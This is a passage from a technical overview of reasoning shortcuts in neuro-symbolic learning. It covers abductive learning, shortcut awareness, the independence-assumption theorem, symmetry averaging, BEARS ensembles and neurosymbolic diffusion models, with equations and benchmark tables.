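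Smoothing does limit how badly the concepts can score. Yang and colleagues define shortcut risk as the concept risk minus the answer risk, both measured by logarithmic loss. It can be infinite for an unrestricted extractor. With $n$ combinations of concepts and a knowledge complexity of KC, they prove that smoothing bounds its expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_S] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(n - \mathrm{KC}) + \ln\eta + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln n.$$

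For the driving rule with the green light included, $n = 8$ and KC = 4 if the two answers are equally common. With $\eta = 9$, the bound is 3.93. A simpler argument gives a bound almost as tight. The condition guarantees the true combination a probability of at least 1/64, so its logarithmic loss can't exceed ln 64 ≈ 4.16.

The bound is also lowest at $\eta = 1$, when the extractor gives every combination the same probability and its output carries no information about the image. A low shortcut risk can therefore come from an extractor that is uncertain rather than correct. A version for finite data adds terms for the size of the training set and the flexibility of the network.

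Smoothing requires very little computation. Its practical benefit is harder to judge, because the overview lists no test of smoothing alone on the standard tasks. But Yang and colleagues found that smoothing the labels in abductive learning helped, especially when the answers narrowed down the concepts more.

### Inferring labels from the answers

In abductive learning, a distance function $d$ determines which of the valid concept combinations serves as the training label:

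$$\hat{\mathbf{c}} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{c} \in S(\mathbf{y})} d(\mathbf{c}, f(\mathbf{x})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p(\hat{\mathbf{c}} \mid \mathbf{x}),$$

where $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the extractor's current prediction, $S(\mathbf{y})$ contains the combinations that imply the answer, and $\hat{\mathbf{c}}$ is the chosen label, or pseudo-label.

Suppose the two images show a 4 and a 5, and the answer is their sum, 9. For the first image, the extractor assigns probability 0.5 to 4 and 0.4 to 3. For the second, it assigns 0.7 to 6 and 0.2 to 5. Its best guess is (4, 6), which adds to 10, so abduction has to revise it. Yang and colleagues compare four distance functions, which treat this case differently.

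| Distance function | How it ranks the valid pairs | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | all equally | any of the ten pairs, at random |
| Hamming | by the number of digits to change | (4, 5) or (3, 6), since each changes one digit |
| Confidence | by the extractor's own probabilities | (3, 6), with 0.28 against 0.10 for (4, 5) |
| Pretrained | by the probabilities of a separate, fixed network | whichever pair that network finds most likely |

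The confidence distance can reinforce the extractor's errors. Here it selects a wrong pair because the extractor is already biased towards that pair, and training on it increases the bias.

Choosing pseudo-labels at random can work because the right label is always a candidate, while each wrong label is sometimes ruled out. If all digit pairs are equally common, an image of a 4 gets the pseudo-label 4 about 13.9% of the time, 3 about 12.2% and 5 about 11.9%. An extractor that learns these frequencies will read the image correctly, by a narrow margin. Random choice fails in the toy task, where the 4 always appears with a 5 and gets all ten labels equally often. It also fails with the driving rule, because every "stop" frame gets the same hazard combinations at the same rates, so the pseudo-labels never distinguish a pedestrian from a red light.

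Some examples are more informative than others. Sums of 0 and 18 leave only one possible pair of digits, and sums of 1 and 17 leave two. A developer can train on these first, so that the extractor already recognizes some digits well before training moves to ambiguous sums. *Curriculum Abductive Learning for Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts* develops a strategy of this kind, moving from simple to complex examples.

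### How much abduction lowers the risk

For the zero distance, Yang and colleagues prove that the shortcut risk of abductive learning, $R_A$, satisfies

$$R_A \le R_S - \frac{\ln n}{n-1}\,(n - \mathrm{KC} - 1).$$

For the driving rule above, the reduction is at least 0.89. They take this as evidence that abduction is more robust than methods that add up all the valid combinations, but the theorem doesn't show that training on the abductive loss leads to better concepts. Each method's risk is the concept risk of the same extractor minus that method's training loss. The abductive loss is larger, so its risk is smaller, even though the concepts are unchanged.

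Their other bound depends on how reliably the distance function finds the true combination. If it chooses each wrong combination with a probability of at most $\kappa$, and the extractor satisfies the smoothing condition, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R_A] \le \eta^2\,(n - \mathrm{KC} - 1)\,\kappa.$$

For the driving rule with $\eta = 9$, the bound is $243\kappa$, which is 2.4 when the error probability $\kappa$ is 1% and 0.24 when it is 0.1%. The bound falls to zero as $\kappa$ does, but a distance function that makes so few errors must already encode the concepts.

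The experiments are consistent with this reading. Yang and colleagues built six versions of MNIST-Add, levels I to VI, with 30,000 training examples each. An answer is compatible with an average of 7.4 digit pairs at level I and 8.8 at level VI. The table shows percentage accuracy over five runs per level.

| Method | Digits, level I | Digits, level VI | Digits, all levels | Sums, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
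| Semantic Loss | 33.8 | 8.9 | 27.3 | 68.5 |
| Logic Tensor Network | 39.1 | 7.2 | 21.3 | 40.4 |
| DeepProbLog | 22.9 | 2.8 | 31.7 | 69.7 |
| Abduction, zero distance | 82.2 | 31.6 | 54.0 | 50.3 |
| Abduction, Hamming | 80.6 | 19.5 | 51.8 | 49.2 |
| Abduction, confidence | 89.6 | 4.0 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
| Abduction, pretrained | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 97.2 |

The first three methods did much better on sums than on digits, which is the usual sign of a shortcut. Abduction with the zero or Hamming distance scored about the same on both, so its bad runs seem to have failed to fit the sums at all. Such runs were common, and at level I the digit accuracy of the zero distance had a standard deviation of 32 points. Of the three distances used without a pretrained network, the confidence distance was the best at level I and the worst at level VI, where the rules did less to prevent it from reinforcing its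 own mistakes.

The pretrained distance was reliable at every level, even though its network alone classified only 38.2% of the test digits correctly. The rules exclude most of the network's mistakes, so the extractor learns from cleaner labels than the network could supply. But the network's knowledge of the digits comes from outside the task, presumably from labelled images, so the result is little evidence of how well training works without concept labels.

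On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog identified 57.7% of the concepts correctly. Abduction reached 77.0% with the zero distance, 76.9% with Hamming, 78.5% with confidence and 85.1% with the pretrained network. Action accuracy rose from 69.0% to about 75% with the first three distances and 74.0% with the pretrained network. Despite these gains, all the concept scores are below the roughly 88% that a model would get by reporting every concept as absent.

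### How a wrong explanation becomes fixed

Even a good distance function doesn't determine which solution training reaches, because the pseudo-labels change with the extractor. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, study this feedback for yes-or-no concepts and a fixed set of image features. Their version weights every valid combination by its current probability, rather than picking one, and trains the extractor on the resulting averages.

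If two bits have the answer "different", only (1, 0) and (0, 1) are valid. If the extractor gives the first bit a 0.6 chance of being 1 and the second a 0.3 chance, the probability of (1, 0) is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and that of (0, 1) is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.78 and 0.22. The first bit's target is therefore 0.78, above the current 0.6, and each further step pushes the prediction closer to 1, whether the bit is really a 1 or a 0.

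Gao and Jiang prove that once the total probability of the valid combinations (here 0.54) exceeds one half, training can't move the model away from the explanation it has selected, provided that any two valid combinations differ in at least two concepts and the training steps are small enough. Changing the optimiser within those limits doesn't help. A developer who wants to correct such a model therefore has to intervene early or supply new information.

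The driving rule doesn't meet the first condition, because "red light only" and "both hazards" differ in a single concept. If the extractor is certain of a red light, both values of "pedestrian" give the right answer. The target for "pedestrian" then equals the current prediction, so the frame provides no training signal for it.

The optimiser can affect which explanation the network learns. Gao and Jiang found that, in ordinary training of the whole network, SGD and Adam led to different explanations from the same data. They also prove that training can settle on wrong concepts even when only the true explanation satisfies all the constraints. These wrong concepts violate some constraints, so they aren't a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense, and poor answers can reveal them. A shortcut count of zero therefore doesn't ensure that abduction will find the intended concepts.

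The weighted version has the same gradient as the Semantic Loss, up to a constant factor, so it has the same optima, including the shortcuts. The differences that Yang and colleagues measured between abduction and the other designs must come from how each design chooses its pseudo-labels and trains, rather than from abduction itself.

### Renaming the concepts after training

If a model has learned distinct concepts under the wrong names, a developer can try to correct the names afterwards, using a few labelled images to find out what each predicted value stands for. In the shortcut that survives reconstruction, the values 4, 1, 3 and 6 stand for 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. Renaming them makes every prediction correct without further training of the extractor. If the entropy-trained DeepProbLog models did learn to add five to every digit, ten labelled images would be enough to repair them.

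Marconato and colleagues caution in the overview that this works only if each predicted concept corresponds to exactly one true concept, up to a change of names and values. Avoiding merges doesn't guarantee that correspondence when the extractor takes in the whole input. Suppose it predicts "both hazards" when there is only a pedestrian, predicts "pedestrian only" when there are both hazards, and gets everything else right. No two scenes share a prediction, but the "red light" output now means "exactly one hazard", which isn't the meaning of any single concept in the task.

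Renaming whole combinations of concepts would still repair this extractor, but it requires a labelled example of each combination, up to 2.1 million for the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA. Reconstruction leaves six readings of the two-concept driving rule, including the intended one. Of the other five, renaming single concepts corrects only the swap.

After a collapse, no renaming can recover the concepts. If the extractor gives both the 2 and the 5 the value 4, renaming that value "2" or "5" still mislabels every instance of the other digit. A mixed shortcut has the same problem, since one predicted value stands for different things. For the extractor that reports a red light whenever it sees a red light or a pedestrian, the most accurate new name would be "hazard". That name would make its explanations true, but an ambulance that may pass red lights still couldn't use the output to tell when it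 has to stop for a pedestrian.

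## What a model must do to show which concepts are in doubt

Some shortcuts usually remain after a developer has applied every remedy the budget allows. The developer can then try to make the model shortcut-aware, meaning uncertain about the concepts those shortcuts affect and confident about the rest. Awareness doesn't correct any concept. A model that cannot distinguish pedestrians from red lights still cannot, but users can see from its probabilities that they shouldn't rely on either concept.

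Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the ambulance, which may pass red lights, when there is no red light. If the extractor assigns 99% probability to "red light only", the inference layer gives a 99% probability that the ambulance may proceed. If the extractor instead splits its probability evenly between "red light only" and "pedestrian only", the probability that it may proceed falls to 50%, and the system can brake or alert a human.

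Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) proposed this goal in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* and set three requirements. For calibration, the model should be accurate and highly confident on concepts that no shortcut affects, and have low confidence on the others. For performance, its answers should stay accurate even if shortcuts are present. This requirement rules out an extractor that gives every concept a probability of 0.5, because the driving rule would then give "stop" a probability of 0.75 in every frame. For cost effectiveness, the method should not rely on expensive remedies such as labelling every concept.

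### How confident standard models are in wrong concepts

Expected calibration error measures how well a model meets the first requirement. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. A model that is always 90% confident but right only 40% of the time has an error of 0.5.

Marconato and colleagues measured this for three designs on MNAdd-Half, the addition task with few training pairs. All three got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits. The table shows their calibration errors, first for the digit pairs used in training and then for all other pairs.

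| Design | Sums, training pairs | Digits, training pairs | Sums, other pairs | Digits, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Semantic Loss | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Logic Tensor Network | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

On the training pairs, the models' confidence in their sums was almost perfectly calibrated, so it gave no warning about the digits. On the other pairs, nearly all the sums were wrong and the models were still confident. (A fully confident model with 43% accuracy would have an error of 0.57, so the paper presumably computes accuracy and calibration over different units, such as single digits and pairs.)

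The same problem occurs on driving data. On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog reached an F1 score of 72% on the actions but 34% on the concepts, with a concept calibration error of 0.84.

### Mixing the shortcuts that remain

An aware model has to spread its probability over the readings that training cannot tell apart. Let $\mathcal{A}^*$ be the set of deterministic remappings that fit all the training answers, including the intended one. The target is a mixture that gives each of these remappings a positive weight $w_\alpha$, with all the weights adding up to 1. The probability of predicting $\mathbf{c}$ when the truth is $\mathbf{g}$ is then the total weight of the remappings that send $\mathbf{g}$ to $\mathbf{c}$:

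$$p(\mathbf{c} \mid \mathbf{g}) = \sum_{\alpha \,:\, \alpha(\mathbf{g}) = \mathbf{c}} w_\alpha.$$

In probabilistic logic, the mixture, formally called a mixed shortcut, still answers correctly because every remapping in it does. It is confident about exactly those concepts on which the remappings agree.

The two-concept driving rule has 27 such remappings. For any scene with a hazard, nine of them predict "pedestrian only", nine "red light only" and nine "both". With equal weights, the model gives each of these combinations a probability of 1/3 when the scene has a hazard, and gives "no hazard" a probability of 1 when the road is clear. In both cases, it still predicts the action, "stop" or "go", with probability 1.

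The simplified rule ignores the green light, so a fully aware model should be uncertain about that concept unless labels or further rules determine it. The paper's own illustration instead shows a model that is uncertain about pedestrians and red lights but confident about green lights, and it treats that confidence as correct.

To choose the weights, Marconato and colleagues look for the accurate model with the highest conditional entropy,

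$$H(\mathbf{C} \mid \mathbf{G}) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{g}} \sum_{\mathbf{c}} p(\mathbf{c} \mid \mathbf{g}) \log p(\mathbf{c} \mid \mathbf{g}).$$

For a scene with a hazard, the conditional entropy is 0 bits for a deterministic shortcut and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits for the equal mixture. Unlike the batch entropy in the previous section, it is high only if the predictions vary for the same true scene.

This measure can still mislead. An extractor might confidently predict "red light" for half of all pedestrian images and "pedestrian" for the other half. Its conditional entropy would be 1 bit for those images, but no single prediction would show any doubt. Users need the entropy of each image's prediction, which also requires no concept labels.

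High entropy doesn't make the probabilities match real frequencies, either. If 45 of 50 "stop" frames show only a red light and 5 show only a pedestrian, the equal mixture still gives "pedestrian" a probability of 2/3 in every frame. That probability is useful as a warning but not as an estimate of how often pedestrians appear.

### Why independent predictions cannot express the doubt

Most neuro-symbolic predictors make the independence assumption: given the input, they predict each concept separately and multiply the probabilities,

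$$p(\mathbf{c} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(c_i \mid \mathbf{x}).$$

Assuming that concepts are independent makes it much faster to add up the combinations that imply an answer, but it often makes awareness impossible. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the XOR of two handwritten bits. When one network reads each image alone, the only shortcut flips both bits. For images of a 1 and a 0, an aware model should therefore give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of one half each.

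An independent model would have to give each bit a one-half chance of being 1. Each of the four combinations then has probability 0.25, so half the total goes to (0, 0) and (1, 1), which imply the wrong answer. More generally, if the two bits are 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the wrong combinations have probabilities $pq$ and $(1-p)(1-q)$. Both are zero only if one bit is certainly 1 and the other certainly 0, so an independent model that always answers correctly has to be certain of one reading.

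An independent model learned the answers in all 20 training runs and the flipped bits in 11 of them. Van Krieken and colleagues then compared it with two models that can represent dependence: a joint model, which has one output for each of the four combinations, and an autoregressive model, which predicts one bit and then the other given the first. They trained each model both on the answers alone and with a target that gives equal probability to every combination that implies the answer. The second task in the table has the rule "not both bits are 1", which leaves no shortcut if a network reads each image separately. All figures are percentages.

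| Model | Training | XOR: answers right | XOR: concept calibration error | "Not both": concepts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | answers alone | 99.8 | 55.0 | 99.9 |
| Independent | equal target | 51.5 | 28.7 | 46.3 |
| Joint | answers alone | 99.7 | 45.0 | 69.3 |
| Joint | equal target | 99.7 | 6.6 | 75.7 |
| Autoregressive | answers alone | 99.9 | 55.0 | 99.9 |
| Autoregressive | equal target | 99.9 | 10.2 | 88.8 |

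Dropping the independence assumption is not enough, because the joint and autoregressive models were also badly overconfident on XOR when they trained on answers alone. The equal target fixed most of that overconfidence, but it does harm when the data determine the concepts. On the second task, it lowered the autoregressive model's concept accuracy from 99.9% to 88.8%, because it assigns equal probability to all three combinations that satisfy "not both". A better target would cover only the combinations that a remaining shortcut reaches.

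### The theorem and its exceptions

The general result concerns the confusion set of each true combination $\mathbf{g}$, which contains every combination to which the readings under consideration send it:

$$\mathcal{V}_{\mathbf{g}} = \{\alpha(\mathbf{g}) : \alpha \in \mathcal{A}\}.$$

Van Krieken and colleagues assume that concepts are yes-or-no, that each input determines its concepts, and that each combination of concept values determines one answer. They prove that an independent model can mix all the readings in $\mathcal{A}$ only if, in every confusion set, some concepts have fixed values that guarantee the answer by themselves and the remaining concepts take every possible combination of values. This holds even if the model has unlimited capacity.

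This is because an independent model cannot exclude individual combinations of concept values. If it gives positive probability to both values of each of two concepts, it gives positive probability to all four combinations.

With all 27 readings of the driving rule, the confusion set of a pedestrian scene consists of the three hazard combinations. A set with $m$ free yes-or-no concepts has $2^m$ members, which cannot equal three, so an independent model cannot be aware of all the shortcuts in the driving task.

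One exception is a rule whose answer depends only on the first concept. An independent model can then assign full probability to one value of that concept and any probability to the second concept. Van Krieken and colleagues consider such rules meaningless in practice, but the simplified driving rule does not use the green light. An independent model can therefore express doubt about green lights, though not about which hazard is present.

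This condition is necessary for mixing the readings with at least one set of positive weights. A weight of 0.001 counts as positive, so a model can meet the formal definition and still be almost certain of a wrong reading. Representing *every* possible weighting is harder. An independent model can represent them all if and only if each confusion set contains either one combination or two that differ in a single concept.

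### Objections to the independence result

The theorem was partly a response to a dispute. In 2024, the same four researchers had argued that independence biases training towards overconfident solutions. Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) replied in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that the bias came from leaving out training examples that violate the rule.

They tested this in DeepProbLog with the "not both" rule, using two digit images to represent a red and a green light. When trained on examples that satisfied the rule and examples that violated it, independent networks learned the digits almost perfectly. Without the violating examples, the model predicted that both lights were off for every input, even when both were on. A single network with one output per combination did worse than the independent ones. It recognised when both lights were on, but favoured the same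 permitted combination for all other inputs.

The experiment shows that independence can help. But the violating examples determine what a 1 looks like and leave no shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show that an independent model can be aware of shortcuts.

Faronius and Dos Martires also point out that DeepProbLog can represent any distribution, since it extends a Turing-complete language. This is compatible with the theorem, which takes the program as given. A programmer could add a hidden coin toss to the XOR program and flip both bits if it lands heads. The two bits would then depend on each other through the coin toss. Van Krieken and colleagues note that standard benchmarks supply fixed programs without such additions.

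In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) describe as a misconception the belief that symbolic concepts must be independent. They argue that independence is a modelling choice and that several existing families of models represent joint distributions. The limit therefore applies to predictors that impose independence, including many popular ones, rather than to neuro-symbolic AI as a whole.

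### Deriving the target from symmetries of the rules

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, show how to compute an aware prediction from a single trained model. They start from the one-to-one relabellings of the concepts that leave every answer unchanged, which together form a group $G$. The combinations that these relabellings can turn into one another form an orbit. Since the rules treat all members of an orbit alike, the only distribution over it that no relabelling changes is the uniform one. To reach it, the method averages the model's prediction over the group:

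$$\bar{p}(\mathbf{c} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} p(g^{-1} \cdot \mathbf{c} \mid \mathbf{x}).$$

For XOR, the group contains the identity and the flip of both bits. Suppose a model gives (0, 1) a probability of 0.97 and each other combination 0.01. After averaging, (0, 1) and (1, 0) have 0.49 each, and the other two have 0.01 each. The probability that the bits differ is 0.98 before and after. The two bits are not independent in the averaged prediction, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

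Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf tested this on digits from 0 to 5, with training answers that revealed only whether a digit was 0, one of {1, 2}, or one of {3, 4, 5}. Averaging lowered the calibration error on the ambiguous digits from 0.588 to 0.013 and left answer accuracy at 99.6%. An ensemble trained with a version of BEARS had an error of 0.102, and NeSyDM, a diffusion model, had an error of 0.021 after ten times as many training epochs. Neither method receives the symmetries in advance, so the comparison mostly measures the value of knowing them.

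The averaging must use the correct group, and not every wrong group lowers answer accuracy. When the group also mixed 0 with 1 and 2, answer accuracy fell to 83.5%, even though the calibration error on the ambiguous digits was 0.009, slightly better than with the correct group. When the group was too small and covered only {1, 2}, accuracy didn't change, but predictions for 3, 4 and 5 stayed as overconfident as before.

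An extractor that has learned nothing can also look aware. On an XOR task about whether digits are odd or even, an independent model trained with the equal target gave every bit a probability of one half. Its calibration error was 0.016 and its entropy was the highest possible, almost the same as for the averaged model, but it got only 50% of the answers right, while the averaged model got 97%.

Developers can find the symmetries of larger rule sets with existing software for graph symmetries. However, one-to-one relabellings don't cover shortcuts that merge concepts. For example, the driving rule stays the same if "pedestrian" and "red light" exchange names. An extractor that reports both hazards in every "stop" frame still reports both after the exchange, so averaging the two versions leaves it fully confident, and wrong whenever only one hazard is present. To make the extractor divide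 its confidence among all three hazard combinations, the developer would have to include relabellings of whole combinations in the average.

Symmetries of the rules also miss shortcuts caused by gaps in the data. In MNAdd-EvenOdd, adding five to every digit preserves the sums of the training pairs but not addition in general. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf leave open how to estimate symmetries from data, and their experiments use only a few concepts and groups small enough to list in full.

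### Confident errors that remain

A trained model mixes only the readings that training found. If all of them label pedestrians as red lights, the model does too, with near certainty, even though the intended reading also fits the answers. High confidence therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut, and neither does agreement between separately trained models.

The definition of awareness also covers only scenes in the training support. If no training frame shows a pedestrian in front of a green light, nothing in the training objective makes the model less confident when given such a scene.

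## Building shortcut-aware models: ensembles and diffusion

Two methods try to make a predictor represent several interpretations of the concepts at once, without using concept labels. BEARS (BE Aware of Reasoning Shortcuts) trains several concept extractors, encourages them to learn different interpretations, and averages their predictions. NeSyDM, a neurosymbolic diffusion model, trains a single extractor that predicts the concepts step by step, so later predictions can depend on earlier ones.

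### How BEARS trains an ensemble

Marconato and colleagues build the ensemble one member at a time:

1. Train a concept extractor on the answers in the usual way.
2. Start a new extractor from different random weights. Train it on the answers too, but also reward it for predicting different concepts from the existing members, which no longer change.
3. Repeat step 2 until the ensemble has the chosen size.
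4. For a new input, average the members' probabilities for each combination of concepts, then apply the rules to the average.

Member $t$ maximises the average, over the training examples, of

$$\log p_t(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}) \;+\; \gamma_1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t(\mathbf{C}\mid\mathbf{x})\,\big\|\,\bar p_t(\mathbf{C}\mid\mathbf{x})\big) \;+\; \gamma_2\, H\big(p_t(\mathbf{C}\mid\mathbf{x})\big), \qquad \bar p_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j.$$

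The log-likelihood keeps the answers accurate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the new member's concept predictions are from the ensemble's average, which includes the new member. The entropy $H$ rewards the new member for being uncertain. The developer chooses the weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$.

Suppose a pedestrian crosses and there is no red light. The first member predicts a red light for either hazard. If the second member does the same, it matches the average of the two members' predictions and the divergence is 0. If it instead predicts a pedestrian for either hazard, the average gives its prediction a probability of one half, and the divergence is log 2 ≈ 0.69. Both versions of the second member give "stop" a probability of 1, so only the divergence favours the version that predicts a pedestrian.

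If labels or further rules determine what a green light is, both members also classify green lights correctly. For a pedestrian in front of a green light, the ensemble then assigns probability 1 to the green light and splits its probability evenly between "pedestrian only" and "red light only".

The ensemble has to average the probabilities of whole combinations of concepts. If a developer averaged each concept separately and then treated the concepts as independent, pedestrian and red light would each have a probability of 0.5, and the probability of "stop" would fall to 0.75. Averaging the combinations keeps it at 1, so an ensemble of predictors that each treat the concepts as independent can represent uncertainty that no single one of them can.

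The two extra terms come from an identity: the entropy of the averaged prediction equals the members' average divergence from it plus their average entropy. An ensemble can reach the highest entropy that accurate answers allow with at most as many members as there are readings. The driving rule with two concepts has 27 readings, but three members are enough. For any hazard, one predicts "pedestrian only", another "red light only" and the last "both".

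Implementations of BEARS should follow the formula above rather than the paper's pseudocode. Taken literally, the pseudocode adds the divergence and the entropy to a loss that training minimises, which would make the ensemble members more similar.

### Calibration compared with other uncertainty methods

Marconato and colleagues compared BEARS with four general methods for reducing overconfidence. Dropout switches off random neurons at prediction time and averages the results. The Laplace approximation places a normal distribution around the trained weights and averages the predictions from weights sampled from it. A probabilistic concept bottleneck outputs a normal distribution for each concept. A plain ensemble trains several extractors with a diversity term that ignores the rules.

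The table shows the calibration error of the digits on MNAdd-Half, averaged over five runs. The figure before the slash is for the digit pairs used in training, and the one after it is for all other pairs.

| Method added | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.88 | 0.70 / 0.87 |
| dropout | 0.69 / 0.86 | 0.70 / 0.88 | 0.69 / 0.87 |
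| Laplace approximation | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.59 / 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.73 |
| probabilistic bottleneck | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.88 | 0.69 / 0.86 |
| plain ensemble | 0.64 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.78 | 0.69 / 0.87 |
| BEARS | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.38 / 0.37 | 0.36 / 0.32 |

BEARS roughly halved the calibration error, a much larger reduction than any other method achieved. The Laplace approximation and dropout only explore variations of one trained network, whereas another shortcut usually requires very different weights. The plain ensemble can reach other shortcuts, but little in its training pushed its members towards different ones. With an error of 0.37, BEARS is still far from well calibrated.

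BEARS did not raise digit accuracy on the training pairs above the base models' 43%. Three of MNAdd-Half's seven ordered training pairs contain only 0s and 1s, and 3/7 is 42.9%, so the models evidently read every 0 and 1 correctly and almost every 2, 3 and 4 wrongly.

The ensemble's uncertainty was high for every digit value except 0. It was high even for 1, although every reading that fits the data labels images of a 1 correctly. This uncertainty is justified because one of the two shortcuts also labels images of a 3 as 1, so the model should be uncertain about which images to label 1.

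Accuracy on the training sums stayed at 98% or more. For DeepProbLog, the calibration error of the sums rose slightly on the training pairs, from 0.02 to 0.09, but fell from 0.92 to 0.39 on unseen pairs. For images of a 3 and a 4, which never occur together in training, the three readings give the sums 7, 5 and 3. An ensemble that contains all three readings can therefore give its answer low confidence, while a single model confidently gives one sum. The Semantic Loss benefited less. Its calibration error on unseen pairs fell only from 0.95 to 0.75, presumably because a separate neural layer produces its answers.

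Results on MNAdd-EvenOdd were similar. BEARS lowered the digits' calibration error from 0.81 to 0.25 for DeepProbLog, from 0.82 to 0.34 for the Semantic Loss and from 0.64 to 0.11 for the Logic Tensor Network. Plain ensembles lowered it to 0.69, 0.77 and 0.32, respectively.

On BDD-OIA, the 2024 paper reports a concept calibration error of 0.84 for DeepProbLog and 0.58 for BEARS. The probabilistic bottleneck scored 0.68, the plain ensemble 0.79, dropout 0.83 and the Laplace approximation 0.85. The NeSyDM paper later reported bugs in the code for the driving metrics and gave corrected errors of 0.39 for DeepProbLog and 0.16 for BEARS, so BEARS still improves calibration. It did not recompute the other four methods, so how they compare remains uncertain.

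In the corrected figures, BEARS also raised the concept F1 from 10.4 to 19.3 out of 100 and lowered the action F1 from 63.7 to 60.8. The model still predicts the concepts very poorly, but it is much less confident in those predictions.

### The cost of each extra member

Marconato and colleagues describe 5 to 10 ensemble members as enough for a large improvement. They used 5 for the digit and Kandinsky tasks, but their result on the driving task BDD-OIA, which has far more shortcuts, depends on an ensemble of 20.

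On MNAdd-Half, a training batch for the fifth ensemble member took 6.6 times as long as one for an ordinary DeepProbLog model, because the existing members also had to process every image. The factor was 8.5 for the Semantic Loss and 7.2 for the Logic Tensor Network, but only 1.5 for the fifth member of a plain DeepProbLog ensemble.

If the time per batch rises steadily with each member, five members take about 19 times as long to train as one DeepProbLog model, and ten take about 73 times as long. A developer can avoid most of this extra time by storing the existing members' predictions for the training images, since those members no longer change. Training would then take closer to 5 times as long for five members and 10 times as long for ten, in line with the linear growth that Marconato and colleagues describe.

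Prediction with the ensemble took about as long as with dropout or the Laplace approximation. The number of members still matters in a driving system, because each one has to process every frame.

### Revealing concepts one step at a time

NeSyDM, which van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, uses masked diffusion, a technique that also generates text. It produces one sample of the concepts as follows:

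1. Mask every concept, so that its value is unknown.
2. From the image and any concepts already revealed, predict a probability for each masked concept.
3. Draw values from these probabilities and reveal one or more of them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no concept is masked.

For the frame with only a pedestrian, the network might first give "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each. If it then draws and reveals "no pedestrian", it can raise the probability of "red light" to 1, and if it reveals "pedestrian", it can lower it to 0. Half the samples are then "pedestrian only" and half "red light only", and all of them imply "stop".

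Within each step, the network predicts the masked concepts independently, so existing inference methods for independent predictors still work. Dependence between concepts comes from conditioning each step on the values revealed before it. Concepts revealed in the same step remain independent, so a task with many dependent concepts needs many steps.

Even with independent predictions, adding up all the combinations that imply an answer can take too long. NeSyDM can instead estimate the gradient from samples. It draws several combinations, applies the rules to each and raises the probability of those that give the right answer. If all the samples are wrong, the method learns nothing from them. To make this less likely, it scores each part of the answer separately, for example each of the four driving actions. NeSyDM therefore works best when the answer splits into parts or when exact inference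 is feasible.

### The three parts of the diffusion loss

Ordinary masked diffusion hides parts of a known example and learns to restore them. A neuro-symbolic predictor has no known concepts to hide, so NeSyDM samples concepts from its own network instead and, at each step, favors the samples that agree best with the correct answer. These sampled concepts resemble the pseudo-labels of abductive learning.

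Training then picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1 at random and masks each stand-in concept with probability $t$. With the masking schedule used in the experiments, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\frac{\gamma_c}{t}\sum_i \log p(c_i \mid \mathbf{c}^t, \mathbf{x}) \;-\; \gamma_y \sum_j \log \sum_{\mathbf{c}' :\, \beta^*_j(\mathbf{c}') = y_j} p(\mathbf{c}' \mid \mathbf{c}^t, \mathbf{x})\Big] \;-\; \gamma_H\, H\big(q(\mathbf{c}\mid\mathbf{y},\mathbf{x})\big),$$

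where $\mathbf{c}$ is the stand-in, $\mathbf{c}^t$ its partly masked version, and $\beta^*_j$ the rules for part $j$ of the answer. The distribution $q$ is the one that produces the stand-ins.

- The concept loss, with weight $\gamma_c$, trains the network to restore the masked concepts.
- The answer loss, with weight $\gamma_y$, trains it to complete the revealed concepts in a way that implies the right answer. If the stand-in has "no pedestrian" revealed and the answer is "stop", the network has to predict a red light.
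- The entropy term, with weight $\gamma_H$, encourages the stand-ins to cover all the combinations that fit the answer.

With equal weights, this loss can still favour a confident shortcut. The earlier model, which splits its probability evenly between "pedestrian only" and "red light only", has a concept loss of log 2, which the entropy term cancels. But in a third of the training steps, both concepts are masked, and two independent predictions of 0.5 give "stop" a probability of only 0.75. This adds about 0.10 to the average loss, whereas a model that is certain of either reading has a loss of 0.

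Awareness therefore depends on how the developer weights the terms. For the two digit tasks, van Krieken and colleagues set $\gamma_c$ to 0.0000015, $\gamma_y$ to 1 and $\gamma_H$ to 1.6. With these weights, the need to answer correctly is almost all that offsets the reward for entropy. They found that high entropy weights slowed training considerably, while low ones could leave the model uncalibrated.

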